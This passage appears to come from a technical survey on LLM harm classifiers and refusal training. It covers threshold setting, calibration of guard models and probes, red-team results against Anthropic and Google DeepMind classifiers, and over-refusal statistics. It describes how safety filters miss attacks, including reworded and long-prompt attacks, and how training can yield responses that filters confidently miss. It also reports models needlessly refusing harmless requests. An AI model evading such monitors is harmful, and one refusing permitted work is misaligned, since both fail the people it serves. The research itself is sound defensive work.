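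Classifiers fine-tuned from a plain pretrained model did better than those fine-tuned from a finished assistant, perhaps because the assistant had already learned a broader idea of harm. Classifiers that gave their verdict in words, using the language model's existing output layer, did better than those with a new linear layer. The researchers suggest that a new layer is more likely to overfit and makes less use of what the model has already learned. They still used a new layer for the classifier that checks answers, because it can easily score an answer as it is being written.

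The system has one threshold for the user's input and another for the model's answer. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within three limits. The system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. It could also flag at most 5% of single WildChat messages.

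At these thresholds, the system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types excluded from training, while the model alone blocked 14%. The system also refused an extra 19 of 5,000 real conversations (0.38%). With so few extra refusals, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

An earlier prototype, which covered a wider range of weapons, had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to beat it, and none got detailed answers to all ten test questions. As with Redwood's injury filter, some of that robustness came from flagging a lot of harmless text. An improved version for the same topics had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% and also let fewer attacks through. Moving a threshold can't reduce both kinds of error, so the classifier had probably become better at ranking harmful text above harmless text. The comparison somewhat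 overstates the improvement, because the attackers had designed their attempts to beat the prototype.

### Chemistry questions that a threshold can't fix

Rates varied widely around the 0.38% average, depending on the kind of question. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused.

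Raising the threshold would let more of the GPQA questions through, along with any attacks that score no higher than those questions, so the classifier has to get better at scoring attacks above the questions. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of several sizes, with thresholds set so that each blocked the same share of attacks. The larger classifiers generally flagged fewer questions from both tests.

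Since every classifier blocked the same share of attacks, a more lenient threshold can't explain the difference. The larger classifiers ranked harmless chemistry lower relative to attacks, most likely because their features captured the chemistry better. The researchers trained the features and final layer together, so the experiment does not prove which improved. They also compared the classifiers at thresholds where each blocked only 20% of attacks. A real service would need to block far more, and the larger classifiers' advantage could be bigger or smaller at that level.

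### A loss that favours the highest scores

Cunningham and colleagues wanted their probe to stop a harmful answer while the model was still writing it. But they had only one label for each exchange, and the early part of a harmful exchange is often harmless. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same general chemistry and only one turns to weapons. Applying an ordinary loss at every word labels that shared beginning "harmful" in one exchange and "benign" in the other, so the probe learns to assign it a 50% probability of harm.

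Their solution has two parts. The probe computes a score at each token, which is a word or part of a word, and training averages the scores over the last 16 tokens so that one stray high score has less effect. Training then weights the loss at each position *t* by

*w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ) / (sum of e^(*z*) over all positions in the exchange)

where *z* is the averaged score. A position with a score of −4 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one with a score of 4. The probe can therefore give a harmless beginning a low score at almost no cost, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. In a benign exchange, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight. This suits a detector that stops the answer as soon as it flags anything.

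Unlike the class weights discussed earlier, these weights add up to 1 within each exchange, so they change how much each position counts without making harmful exchanges count more as a class. Both parts of the method lowered the share of successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

The probe learned from the probabilities that a fine-tuned classifier had assigned to the exchanges, although ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not help. When the probe read every layer of the model, the share of successful attacks fell to about 1.4%. The probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more benign scientific requests.

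### What 0.1% of WildChat means in practice

To compare these detectors, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector refused 0.1% of WildChat. This step, which they call calibration, sets only the false-alarm rate on WildChat and doesn't make the probabilities accurate. There is little reason to expect accurate probabilities from training with this loss, because the loss weights depend on the probe's own scores.

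The researchers also ran four complete systems on real traffic and paid people to attack them. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Real traffic refused | Attack queries | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
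| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The final system refused a far smaller share of traffic than the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but most of that reduction probably came from a stricter threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. The two papers covered different weapons and used different underlying models, so the threshold may not explain the whole reduction.

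The first three systems refused a smaller share of real traffic than the 0.1% they were set to refuse on WildChat. WildChat therefore seems to overestimate refusals on Anthropic's traffic, but it could underestimate them on another service. A refusal rate is also a poor guide to precision. On the service with a million messages a day, a 0.05% rate would mean 500 refusals. If 100 of the day's messages were dangerous, at most one refusal in five could be correct.

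The final system had the lowest rate of serious failures, but the evidence that it is more robust is weak. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none.

In this system the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. The threshold for passing an exchange on can be low, because a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

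The first stage also changes the base rate of dangerous messages in the second. If the probe forwarded 55,000 of the million messages, including all 100 dangerous ones, one message in 550 would be dangerous instead of one in 10,000. The benign messages it forwarded would also look more suspicious than most benign messages. A developer who wants accurate probabilities from the second stage therefore has to calibrate it on messages the probe has forwarded.

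### Google DeepMind's two prices for a false alarm

Harmless questions about computer security often resemble requests for help with an attack, so Kramár and colleagues treated two kinds of false alarm separately. The first, "overtriggering", is flagging ordinary prompts, which they took from coding and chat traffic and from Gemini's training data. The second is flagging "hard negatives", benign security questions that experts chose because they resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach.

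The probe was trained with an unweighted loss on a set of examples of which at most 62% were attacks. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier trained on a mix with 62% attacks would give log-odds scores (in natural log units) about 9.7 too high for a service where one message in 10,000 is an attack. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that, because the probe had so many attacks to learn from, more benign prompts of the same kind would have improved its ranking little.

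Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold directly from error rates on validation data, so they did not need to correct the scores. They minimised a weighted average of these rates, weighting the overtriggering rate by 50 and the miss rate by 5. Hard negatives had a weight of 2, but the validation data contained none, so they did not affect the threshold.

These weights apply to error rates rather than to individual messages, so a single miss can count more than a single false alarm even though the weight on false alarms is ten times the weight on misses. On the service with a million messages a day, each miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1, which lowers that number to 200. The table shows how the choice of weight affected the same probe design.

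| | Miss weight 5 | Miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Benign security questions flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Attacks reworded by a language model missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. The two columns may therefore describe different probes as well as different thresholds. The choice of design mattered much more than the choice of starting point, since the gap in test error between the best design and a simple linear probe was more than 13 times the typical gain from picking a good starting point.

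The validation prompts came from a different Google product than the training traffic and contained no coding, while the ordinary test prompts were all about coding. The 0.7% therefore comes from a harder test of the threshold than a random split of the same data would have provided.

### Finding an attack in a very long prompt

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attack may take up only a hundred of them. The probe has to combine the scores of all the tokens into one score for the prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts only and set every threshold on short prompts. They then tested the probes on very long ones, with these results:

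| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes a short attack: in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token attack has 1/9,000 of the total weight. Taking the highest scores avoids this, but a harmless prompt of that length has 900,000 chances to produce a stray high score. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the highest scores removes many of the stray ones and still leaves a short attack visible. This worked about as well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

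The worst results may reflect a badly placed threshold as well as a poor ranking. The probe that used the highest scores missed no long attacks, so a higher threshold for long prompts might have prevented many of its false alarms. The error rates cover only one threshold, so they do not show how many. A developer whose inputs vary greatly in length should check the false-positive rate separately for short and long messages.

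### Turning the word "unsafe" into a score

Many harm detectors are guard models, language models fine-tuned to read a message and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, calculate the probability of harm from just two of these:

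P(unsafe) = e^(*z*_unsafe) / (e^(*z*_unsafe) + e^(*z*_safe))

A guard model's log-odds of harm are *z*_unsafe − *z*_safe, the difference between its logits for "unsafe" and "safe". If the logits are 14 and 11, the score is 3 and the probability of harm is 95%. In most language models, each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, so the difference between two logits is also a weighted sum of those features. A guard model is therefore a linear classifier on top of a fine-tuned network, and a developer who has access to those features can refit the classifier like any other final layer.

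Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by stated confidence. The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' answers. The error also varied widely between datasets, from 7.6% to 33.4% for Llama Guard 3 on prompts. Most of the models they plotted made the majority of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

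A guard model can classify prompts well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Small changes in wording can also change the scores. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing one short reply changed Llama Guard 3's safety score by as much as 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number fitted on held-out data. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied it to general-purpose language models used as moderators. The best divisor ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut the calibration error to between about a sixth and a third of its original size. With a divisor of 9, a score of 9 falls to 1, and the predicted probability falls from 99.99% to 73%. Decisions at the default threshold do not change.

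Temperature scaling does not correct for the base rate, because dividing a score of 0 by any number still gives 0. A guard model that is perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign messages would need 9.2 subtracted from its scores on the service where one message in 10,000 is dangerous. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data, worked well for users' prompts. It measures the score a guard model gives to an input without content and subtracts that from every score. This removes the model's built-in bias towards one answer, but it doesn't measure how common harm is on a particular service.

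Some scores are too coarse for any of these corrections. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard model that answers directly with one that writes out its reasoning first. The direct model had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. For the reasoning model, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, probably because the written reasoning had already determined the answer. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

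Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard model that estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, instead of directly estimating the probability that the text is unsafe. Its score is the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates. By Bayes' rule, this is the part of the log-odds that does not depend on the base rate, so a developer can adapt the score to any service by adding the log-odds of harm among that service's messages. If the estimates were exact, flagging messages that score above a threshold would give the highest possible recall for any false-positive rate.

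Lek and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard model. The two also differ in their underlying language models and training data, so the scoring method may not account for the whole gap. Lek and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe. This even split makes the prior log-odds zero, so an ideal conventional guard model would learn the same score.

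### The missing test on harm detection

A limited search found no published study that used freeze-and-refit to compare fine-tuning a harm detector on natural and rebalanced data. *From BERT to Qwen* doesn't allow this comparison because it trained all its hate-speech detectors on resampled data.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained linear probes on every layer of frozen general-purpose language models, selected the internal features with the largest weights, and trained a small neural network on them. They compared this approach with guard models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same language models. Average F1 scores over seven datasets ranged from 85.6% to 86.7% for the frozen features and from 70.7% to 83.4% for the guard models.

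This suggests that a general-purpose model already has most of the features a harm detector needs, but the comparison gave the classifier built on frozen features an advantage. Jiao and colleagues trained it on data from the same seven collections they tested it on, but used the guard models as released. F1 also depends on the threshold. One guard model had a precision of 90% but a recall of 54% on one dataset, so a lower threshold might have raised its F1. The new classifier also did better on a collection it had not trained on, which suggests that familiar data doesn't explain all of its advantage. Jiao and colleagues did not vary the mix of harmful and benign examples.

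If the true base rate is one in 10,000, a test at that rate would need about 20 million benign prompts to go with the 1,969 attacks in Google DeepMind's training data. A developer could use fewer attacks, but then the network would have less to learn from. A more practical experiment would keep all 1,969 attacks and compare an even split with a mix of 1% attacks. The 1% mix would need about 195,000 benign prompts, and companies with large chatbots have that much traffic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more like real traffic could give better classifiers.

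## Refusals, where recognition and action are trained together

With a harm detector, the developer can train the score first and decide afterwards what happens at each score. A language model that refuses dangerous requests learns to recognize them and to refuse them at the same time. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of requests and good responses, which raises the probability of every token in each response. Harmless requests are paired with answers and dangerous ones with refusals. No label marks a request as dangerous, so the model has to infer this from the responses. The same training steps change both the features that distinguish the requests and the words the model produces.

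The share of refusals in the training data therefore acts somewhat like a class weight. If the first few words determine whether the model refuses, training pushes the probability of refusing each kind of request towards the share of such requests that were refused in the data. The log-odds of refusing then depend on the ratio of refusals to answers, just as a harm detector's scores depend on the base rate in its training data. Using 20 times as many refusals adds ln 20, or 3.0, to the log-odds for every request. The log-odds for a cake recipe request might go from −12 to −9, and the model would still answer it, but those for a question about killing weeds might go from −1 to 2, and the model would start refusing it.

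### The share of refusals in the training data

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned small language models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, which were dangerous instructions mostly paired with refusals. Without safety examples, one model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, about 9% of the data, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?".

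In *Llama 2* (2023), too, more safety data led to more needless refusals. With all of the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests but a much larger share of borderline ones. A shifted threshold would have this effect, because it changes the decision only for requests near the threshold. In an extreme case, in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), models were trained on about 700 refusals and no answers. They refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests and 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones.

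The wording of refusals matters as well as their number. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on 1,024 general instructions plus 256 to 2,048 harmful requests. In one version the responses were bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and in another they only explained the danger, without any words of refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmless lookalike requests that each model refused at least in part.

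| | Bare refusals, 256 | Bare refusals, 2,048 | Explanations, 256 | Explanations, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 82 | 35 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B | 45 | 57 | 24 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46 | 61 | 32 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 81 | 29 | 44 |

All of these models complied with at most 6% of the plainly harmful requests in each of two tests, so the extra refusals added very little safety. With bare refusals, needless refusals rose in every model. With explanations, they didn't rise in Llama, rose somewhat less in Gemma and Qwen, and rose about as much in Mistral. If the share of refusals only moved a threshold, the wording of the responses should not make this much difference.

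Fixed phrases seem to be part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, Llama's compliance with one set of harmless lookalikes fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. A model can learn to predict a fixed opening from one alarming word. In another experiment, they added a refusal sentence only where the request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. That is only eight questions out of 50, but compliance also fell for each of the other four words they tried. Changing the decision threshold can't fix this, because the models had learned a shortcut from the word to the refusal.

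More safety data can also fail to make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on mathematics problems and found that attacks sometimes succeeded more often when the share of safety examples was larger. The paper suggests that the model overfitted to the few kinds of risk those examples covered.

Training on harmless counterparts to the refused requests helps more than training on fewer refusals. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), adding such pairs cut needless refusals near the boundary by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in another. Correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points, so the models probably became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal Tokens* trained a model to refuse 2,000 questions about events too recent for it to know, and its refusals of unrelated trivia questions rose from about 0% to 15%. Adding one answerable question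 about dated events for every refusal prevented this.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the activations of three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) to distinguish these cases.

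They tested each model in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language, mostly machine-translated from English. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, including English and Japanese, each made up more than 1% of the archive. Six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each made up less than 0.1%, and seven fell in between. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource languages. The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

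To measure recognition, Aziz and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, using only the high-resource languages. The difference is a direction, and a request's harmfulness score is its position along that direction. In most languages, including low-resource ones, the score had an AUROC above 0.85. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores, so fewer of them reached the range where the models normally refuse. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse more often, and low-resource languages needed a larger amount.

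The scores had therefore shifted while much of the ranking remained, and a new threshold can fix that kind of problem. But the evidence on recognition is limited. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions rather than ones that resembled harmful requests, so the score may partly reflect topic and phrasing, as the probes in *False Sense of Security* did. A high AUROC can also coincide with poor recall at a low false-positive rate, as it did for Llorente-Saguer's harm directions.

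Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier to decide when to intervene. They computed one direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, which gives every request ten coordinates, and fitted a class-balanced logistic regression to those coordinates. The training data had 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per high-resource language, plus 32 of each in the target language. They chose the threshold with the best F1 score on this data. If the classifier flags a request, the method adds a fixed amount of the harmfulness direction while the model writes its response. Otherwise, it subtracts the direction to reduce needless refusals. The model's weights don't change. The table gives the results for the six low-resource languages, in percent.

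| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, before | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 |
| Harmful requests refused, after | 62.7 | 90.8 | 48.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, before | 13.5 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Harmless requests refused, after | 20.2 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Remaining failures the classifier missed | 32.2 | 93.7 | 49.7 |
| Remaining failures it flagged, but the model did not refuse | 67.8 | 6.3 | 50.3 |

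The gap between the two refusal rates averaged 54.5 points, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 for two earlier steering methods given the same data. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed. Without the 32 examples of each kind in the target language, the method still widened the gap for Qwen and Gemma but narrowed it for Llama.

The last two rows show how much a better threshold could achieve. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures are requests that the classifier missed, and Gemma refused about 99% of the harmful requests that the classifier flagged. Lowering the threshold would therefore fix most of Gemma's failures but cause more needless refusals. Two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures are requests that the classifier had already flagged, so a lower threshold would not fix them. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful requests, but Qwen still did not refuse 52%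 of all harmful requests despite the intervention.

A separate test on harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages shows the limit of lowering the threshold. Aziz and colleagues applied the intervention to every request, which is equivalent to setting the threshold low enough to flag everything. Gemma then refused 92.7% of the requests, Qwen 71.5% and Llama 62.4%. To get more refusals from Qwen and Llama, a developer would need a stronger or different intervention, or more training.

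At a realistic base rate, most of the added refusals would be of harmless messages. Averaged over the three models, the refusal rate rose by 23 percentage points for harmful requests and 2.8 for harmless ones. If all the traffic of the service with a million messages a day were in these languages, the models would refuse about 23 more dangerous messages a day and about 28,000 more harmless ones. The absolute refusal rates are also probably a little too high. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and people who checked 600 of them disagreed with it on 45, including 32 that it had wrongly counted as refusals.

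### A marker that works like a threshold

Developers usually adjust refusals by trying different mixes of training data, each of which requires another training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares many mixes of safety and helpfulness data by how often the resulting model breaks the safety policy and how often it refuses harmless requests.

The refusal and answer markers in *Refusal Tokens* avoid this because the operator can change *T*, the probability threshold for the refusal marker, after training. Each response in the fine-tuning data begins with the matching marker, so the model learns to predict the marker and then write a response that fits it. With two markers, lowering *T* from 0.5 to 0.1 is the same as adding ln 9, or about 2.2, to the refusal marker's logit, which is post-hoc logit adjustment applied to a single token.

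The experiments used Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on general conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 answers to harmless requests that resemble those the model should refuse. Only one of the five refusal categories concerned safety. The others included incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The table shows the percentage of requests refused when the model chose the marker itself and when the operator set *T* to 0.1.

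| | Model's own choice | *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Incomplete requests | 90.7 | 95.0 |
| Unsupported requests | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Requests with no definite answer | 85.8 | 88.5 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| Harmless lookalikes | 13.3 | 22.8 |

Lowering the threshold for unsafe requests wasn't worthwhile, because it raised refusals of those requests by only half a point and needless refusals by 9.5 points. Separate markers for each category gave finer control. Lowering the threshold only for requests with no definite answer raised refusals of them from 85.6% to 93.6%, and lowering it for requests that treat the model as a person raised refusals of those from 85.2% to 90.1%. Together, the two changes raised refusals of harmless lookalikes only from 11.6% to 11.9%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers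 chose the thresholds using the same requests they tested on.

Training with the marker also improved refusals before anyone adjusted a threshold. Refusals of harmless lookalikes fell from 18.2% to 13.3%, while correct refusals rose in all five categories, so the marker seems to have helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The marker doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. Of 1,048 responses that began with the refusal marker, the judge counted 29 as answers, and of 323 that began with the answer marker, it counted 46 as refusals. In another experiment, the false-positive rate never fell below about 35%, however high the threshold, because the model had already learned some refusals from the general conversation data. The marker's probability was also poorly calibrated as a prediction of refusal, with a calibration error of 27% that temperature scaling reduced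 only to 23%.

### Toxic text in pretraining

Many developers also filter toxic text out of the pretraining data, long before they teach the model to refuse. This removes a rare class from the stage where the model learns most of its features. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering makes the model's behaviour harder to correct later, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

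Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to detect toxic text. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, and more parts of the network gave very accurate probes.

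Li and colleagues corrected the models with steering, which shifts activations away from toxicity while the model generates text. The table compares a model trained without 4chan text to one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. It reports toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

| | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
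|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic data | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic and had a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering. Toxic data also helped with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. This training lowered ToxiGen toxicity to 38.9 with clean data and 27.5 with 10% toxic data. With ordinary fine-tuning, adding toxic data lowered toxicity by less than two points.

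These results support learning features from data that includes the dangerous class and correcting the behaviour afterwards, but they don't show that the natural mix is best. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data was toxic and rose at higher shares. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. The 4chan posts were also new text rather than repeated examples, so the experiment avoided the main risk of resampling.

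The case for filtering training data is stronger when the danger lies in what a model knows rather than how it talks. A model can know what an insult is and never use one. But if it knows how to grow a pathogen, only its refusals and the filters on its inputs and outputs keep that knowledge from a user, and both sometimes fail. If it never learned the method, a failed refusal reveals much less. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't control what people do to them after release. In the toxicity experiment, training on toxic data helped only when the model was also steered. Under a strong automated attack, the model trained with 10% toxic data produced harmful text for 82% of prompts without steering and 38.5% with strong steering, compared with 80% and 46% for the model trained on clean data.

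Filtering has two problems. A user can put the missing information in the prompt, and a model that has read nothing about a danger may not recognise requests about it. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that filtering toxic text weakened models' ability to identify toxicity. One way to reduce the second problem is to filter dangerous technical details out of the chatbot's training data but train a separate classifier on them and keep that classifier private.

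### Training a model to avoid the threshold

A developer who runs a language model's output through an external filter can also train the model to suit that filter. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose Boundary Guidance, which trains the model to write responses that the filter scores far from its threshold. This makes the model's training depend on the threshold.

Ball and Haupt argue that the filter is least useful at its threshold. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, a response with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm has an expected loss of about one false alarm whether the filter blocks it or not. The expected loss is only 0.1 false alarms if the filter passes a response with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm or blocks one with a 90% chance. They prove a general version of this for filters with the best possible threshold, provided that blocking never becomes less useful,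 and passing never becomes more useful, as the score rises.

They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training favours those that earn a high reward. With *t* as the filter's estimated probability of harm, the reward was

reward = helpfulness + |*t* − 0.5|

The second term is highest for responses that look clearly safe or clearly unsafe, because the filter handles both easily. The filter was Llama Guard 2, with a threshold of 0.5, and GPT-4.1 rated what users would see after filtering. The average harmfulness rating fell for all four models, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B. Helpfulness rose slightly for three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and fell from 2.77 to 2.71 for the largest model. The changes in helpfulness for Qwen2.5-7B and the largest model could be due to chance.

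The method needs a capable model and a capable filter. When Ball and Haupt dropped the helpfulness term, the smallest model refused nearly everything. With a weaker filter, Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Ball and Haupt ran each training set-up only once. They compared the trained models with untrained models behind the same filter, but not with models trained in the usual way to avoid being filtered, so the experiment doesn't show that staying away from the threshold works better than the usual training.

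Ball and Haupt leave the effect of a changed filter to future work, but the reward suggests what would happen if the threshold moved. Training leaves few responses with scores near 0.5, so the operator could no longer catch many more harmful responses by lowering the threshold modestly, for example to 0.3. At a threshold of 0.05, the filter might suddenly block many responses. A score of 0.05 already earns 0.45 of a possible 0.5 from the second term, so training did little to push responses away from it. The operator would have to retrain the model to move scores away from the new threshold.

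The filter's scores may also change meaning after such training. A response can score close to 0 because it is harmless, or because the model has learned harmful wording that the filter misses. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could produce more responses on which the filter is confidently wrong. The developer should therefore measure calibration and recall again on the new model's responses, even if the filter hasn't changed.

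### Where refusals stop behaving like a threshold

In some ways refusals behave like decisions at a threshold. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed models' activations towards refusal along different directions, with increasing strength. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests both rose, and the gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strength, as it would be if a threshold moved through two overlapping groups of scores. But the rates rose faster for some directions than for others, with safety-related directions reaching their maximum sooner than those related to requests the model cannot fulfil.

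A classifier makes one decision per message, while a language model can change course at any token. It may begin with a warning and then answer, or start to answer and then stop. The position of the refusal also affects what the model learns. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal sentence from the beginning of the training responses to the end, Llama's compliance with one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 39% to 60%, although the rest of each response stayed nearly the same. Because generation is random, a model can also respond differently to the same request. In *Refusal Tokens*, a model without the marker gave the same kind of response in all five attempts for 81% of requests, and the marker raised this to 87%.

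Error rates depend on how researchers classify partial answers, and the same response could be a refusal in one study and an answer in another. Kim and Kim count a partial refusal of a harmless request as a failure to comply. Aziz and colleagues count a response as an answer if it gives any substantial part of what the user asked for, even with warnings. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) classifies a response as a refusal if it begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", which would miss the refusals of a model trained only on explanations. For a dangerous request, the more useful measure is the degree to which the response would help someone cause harm.

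The order of training also matters, a factor that does not arise when setting a threshold. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions they could not answer. Teaching the safety refusals first produced high refusal rates but substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy. The reverse order produced both kinds of refusal without that loss.

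Finally, a refusal depends on the developer's policy as well as on the probability of harm. The models in *Safety for Whom?* learned to refuse certain political requests. Two developers could agree on how likely such a request is to cause harm and still disagree about whether to refuse it. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about elections but still refuse to write campaign messages needs to label the two kinds of request differently. Raising or lowering a single threshold would make the model answer more of both or refuse more of both. Separate markers would help only if the developer had trained the model to tell the two apart.

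## Keeping the threshold valid after deployment

A classifier that flags 0.1% of benign messages at launch may flag 2% a few months later, even if nobody has changed it. Attacks may have become more common, messages may look different, or the developer may have updated the language model whose activations a probe reads. A new threshold corrects for only some of these changes.

### Three kinds of change

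Suppose the service with a million messages a day starts receiving 1,000 dangerous ones a day instead of 100, and they look the same as before. Recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 0.1%, so the classifier flags 800 dangerous messages a day instead of 80, still with about 1,000 false alarms. A developer with a fixed limit on false alarms can leave the threshold alone, but one who set it by weighing the harm of missed messages against the harm of false alarms should lower it by ln 10, or 2.3, because the odds that a message is dangerous have risen tenfold.

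Changes in the messages themselves are harder to fix. Exam season might bring thousands of chemistry questions that score higher than the usual benign traffic. The developer can reset the threshold on a fresh benign sample to get back within the false-alarm budget, but the higher threshold will catch fewer attacks. If attackers switch to wording that scores lower than many harmless messages, the classifier has to learn the new wording.

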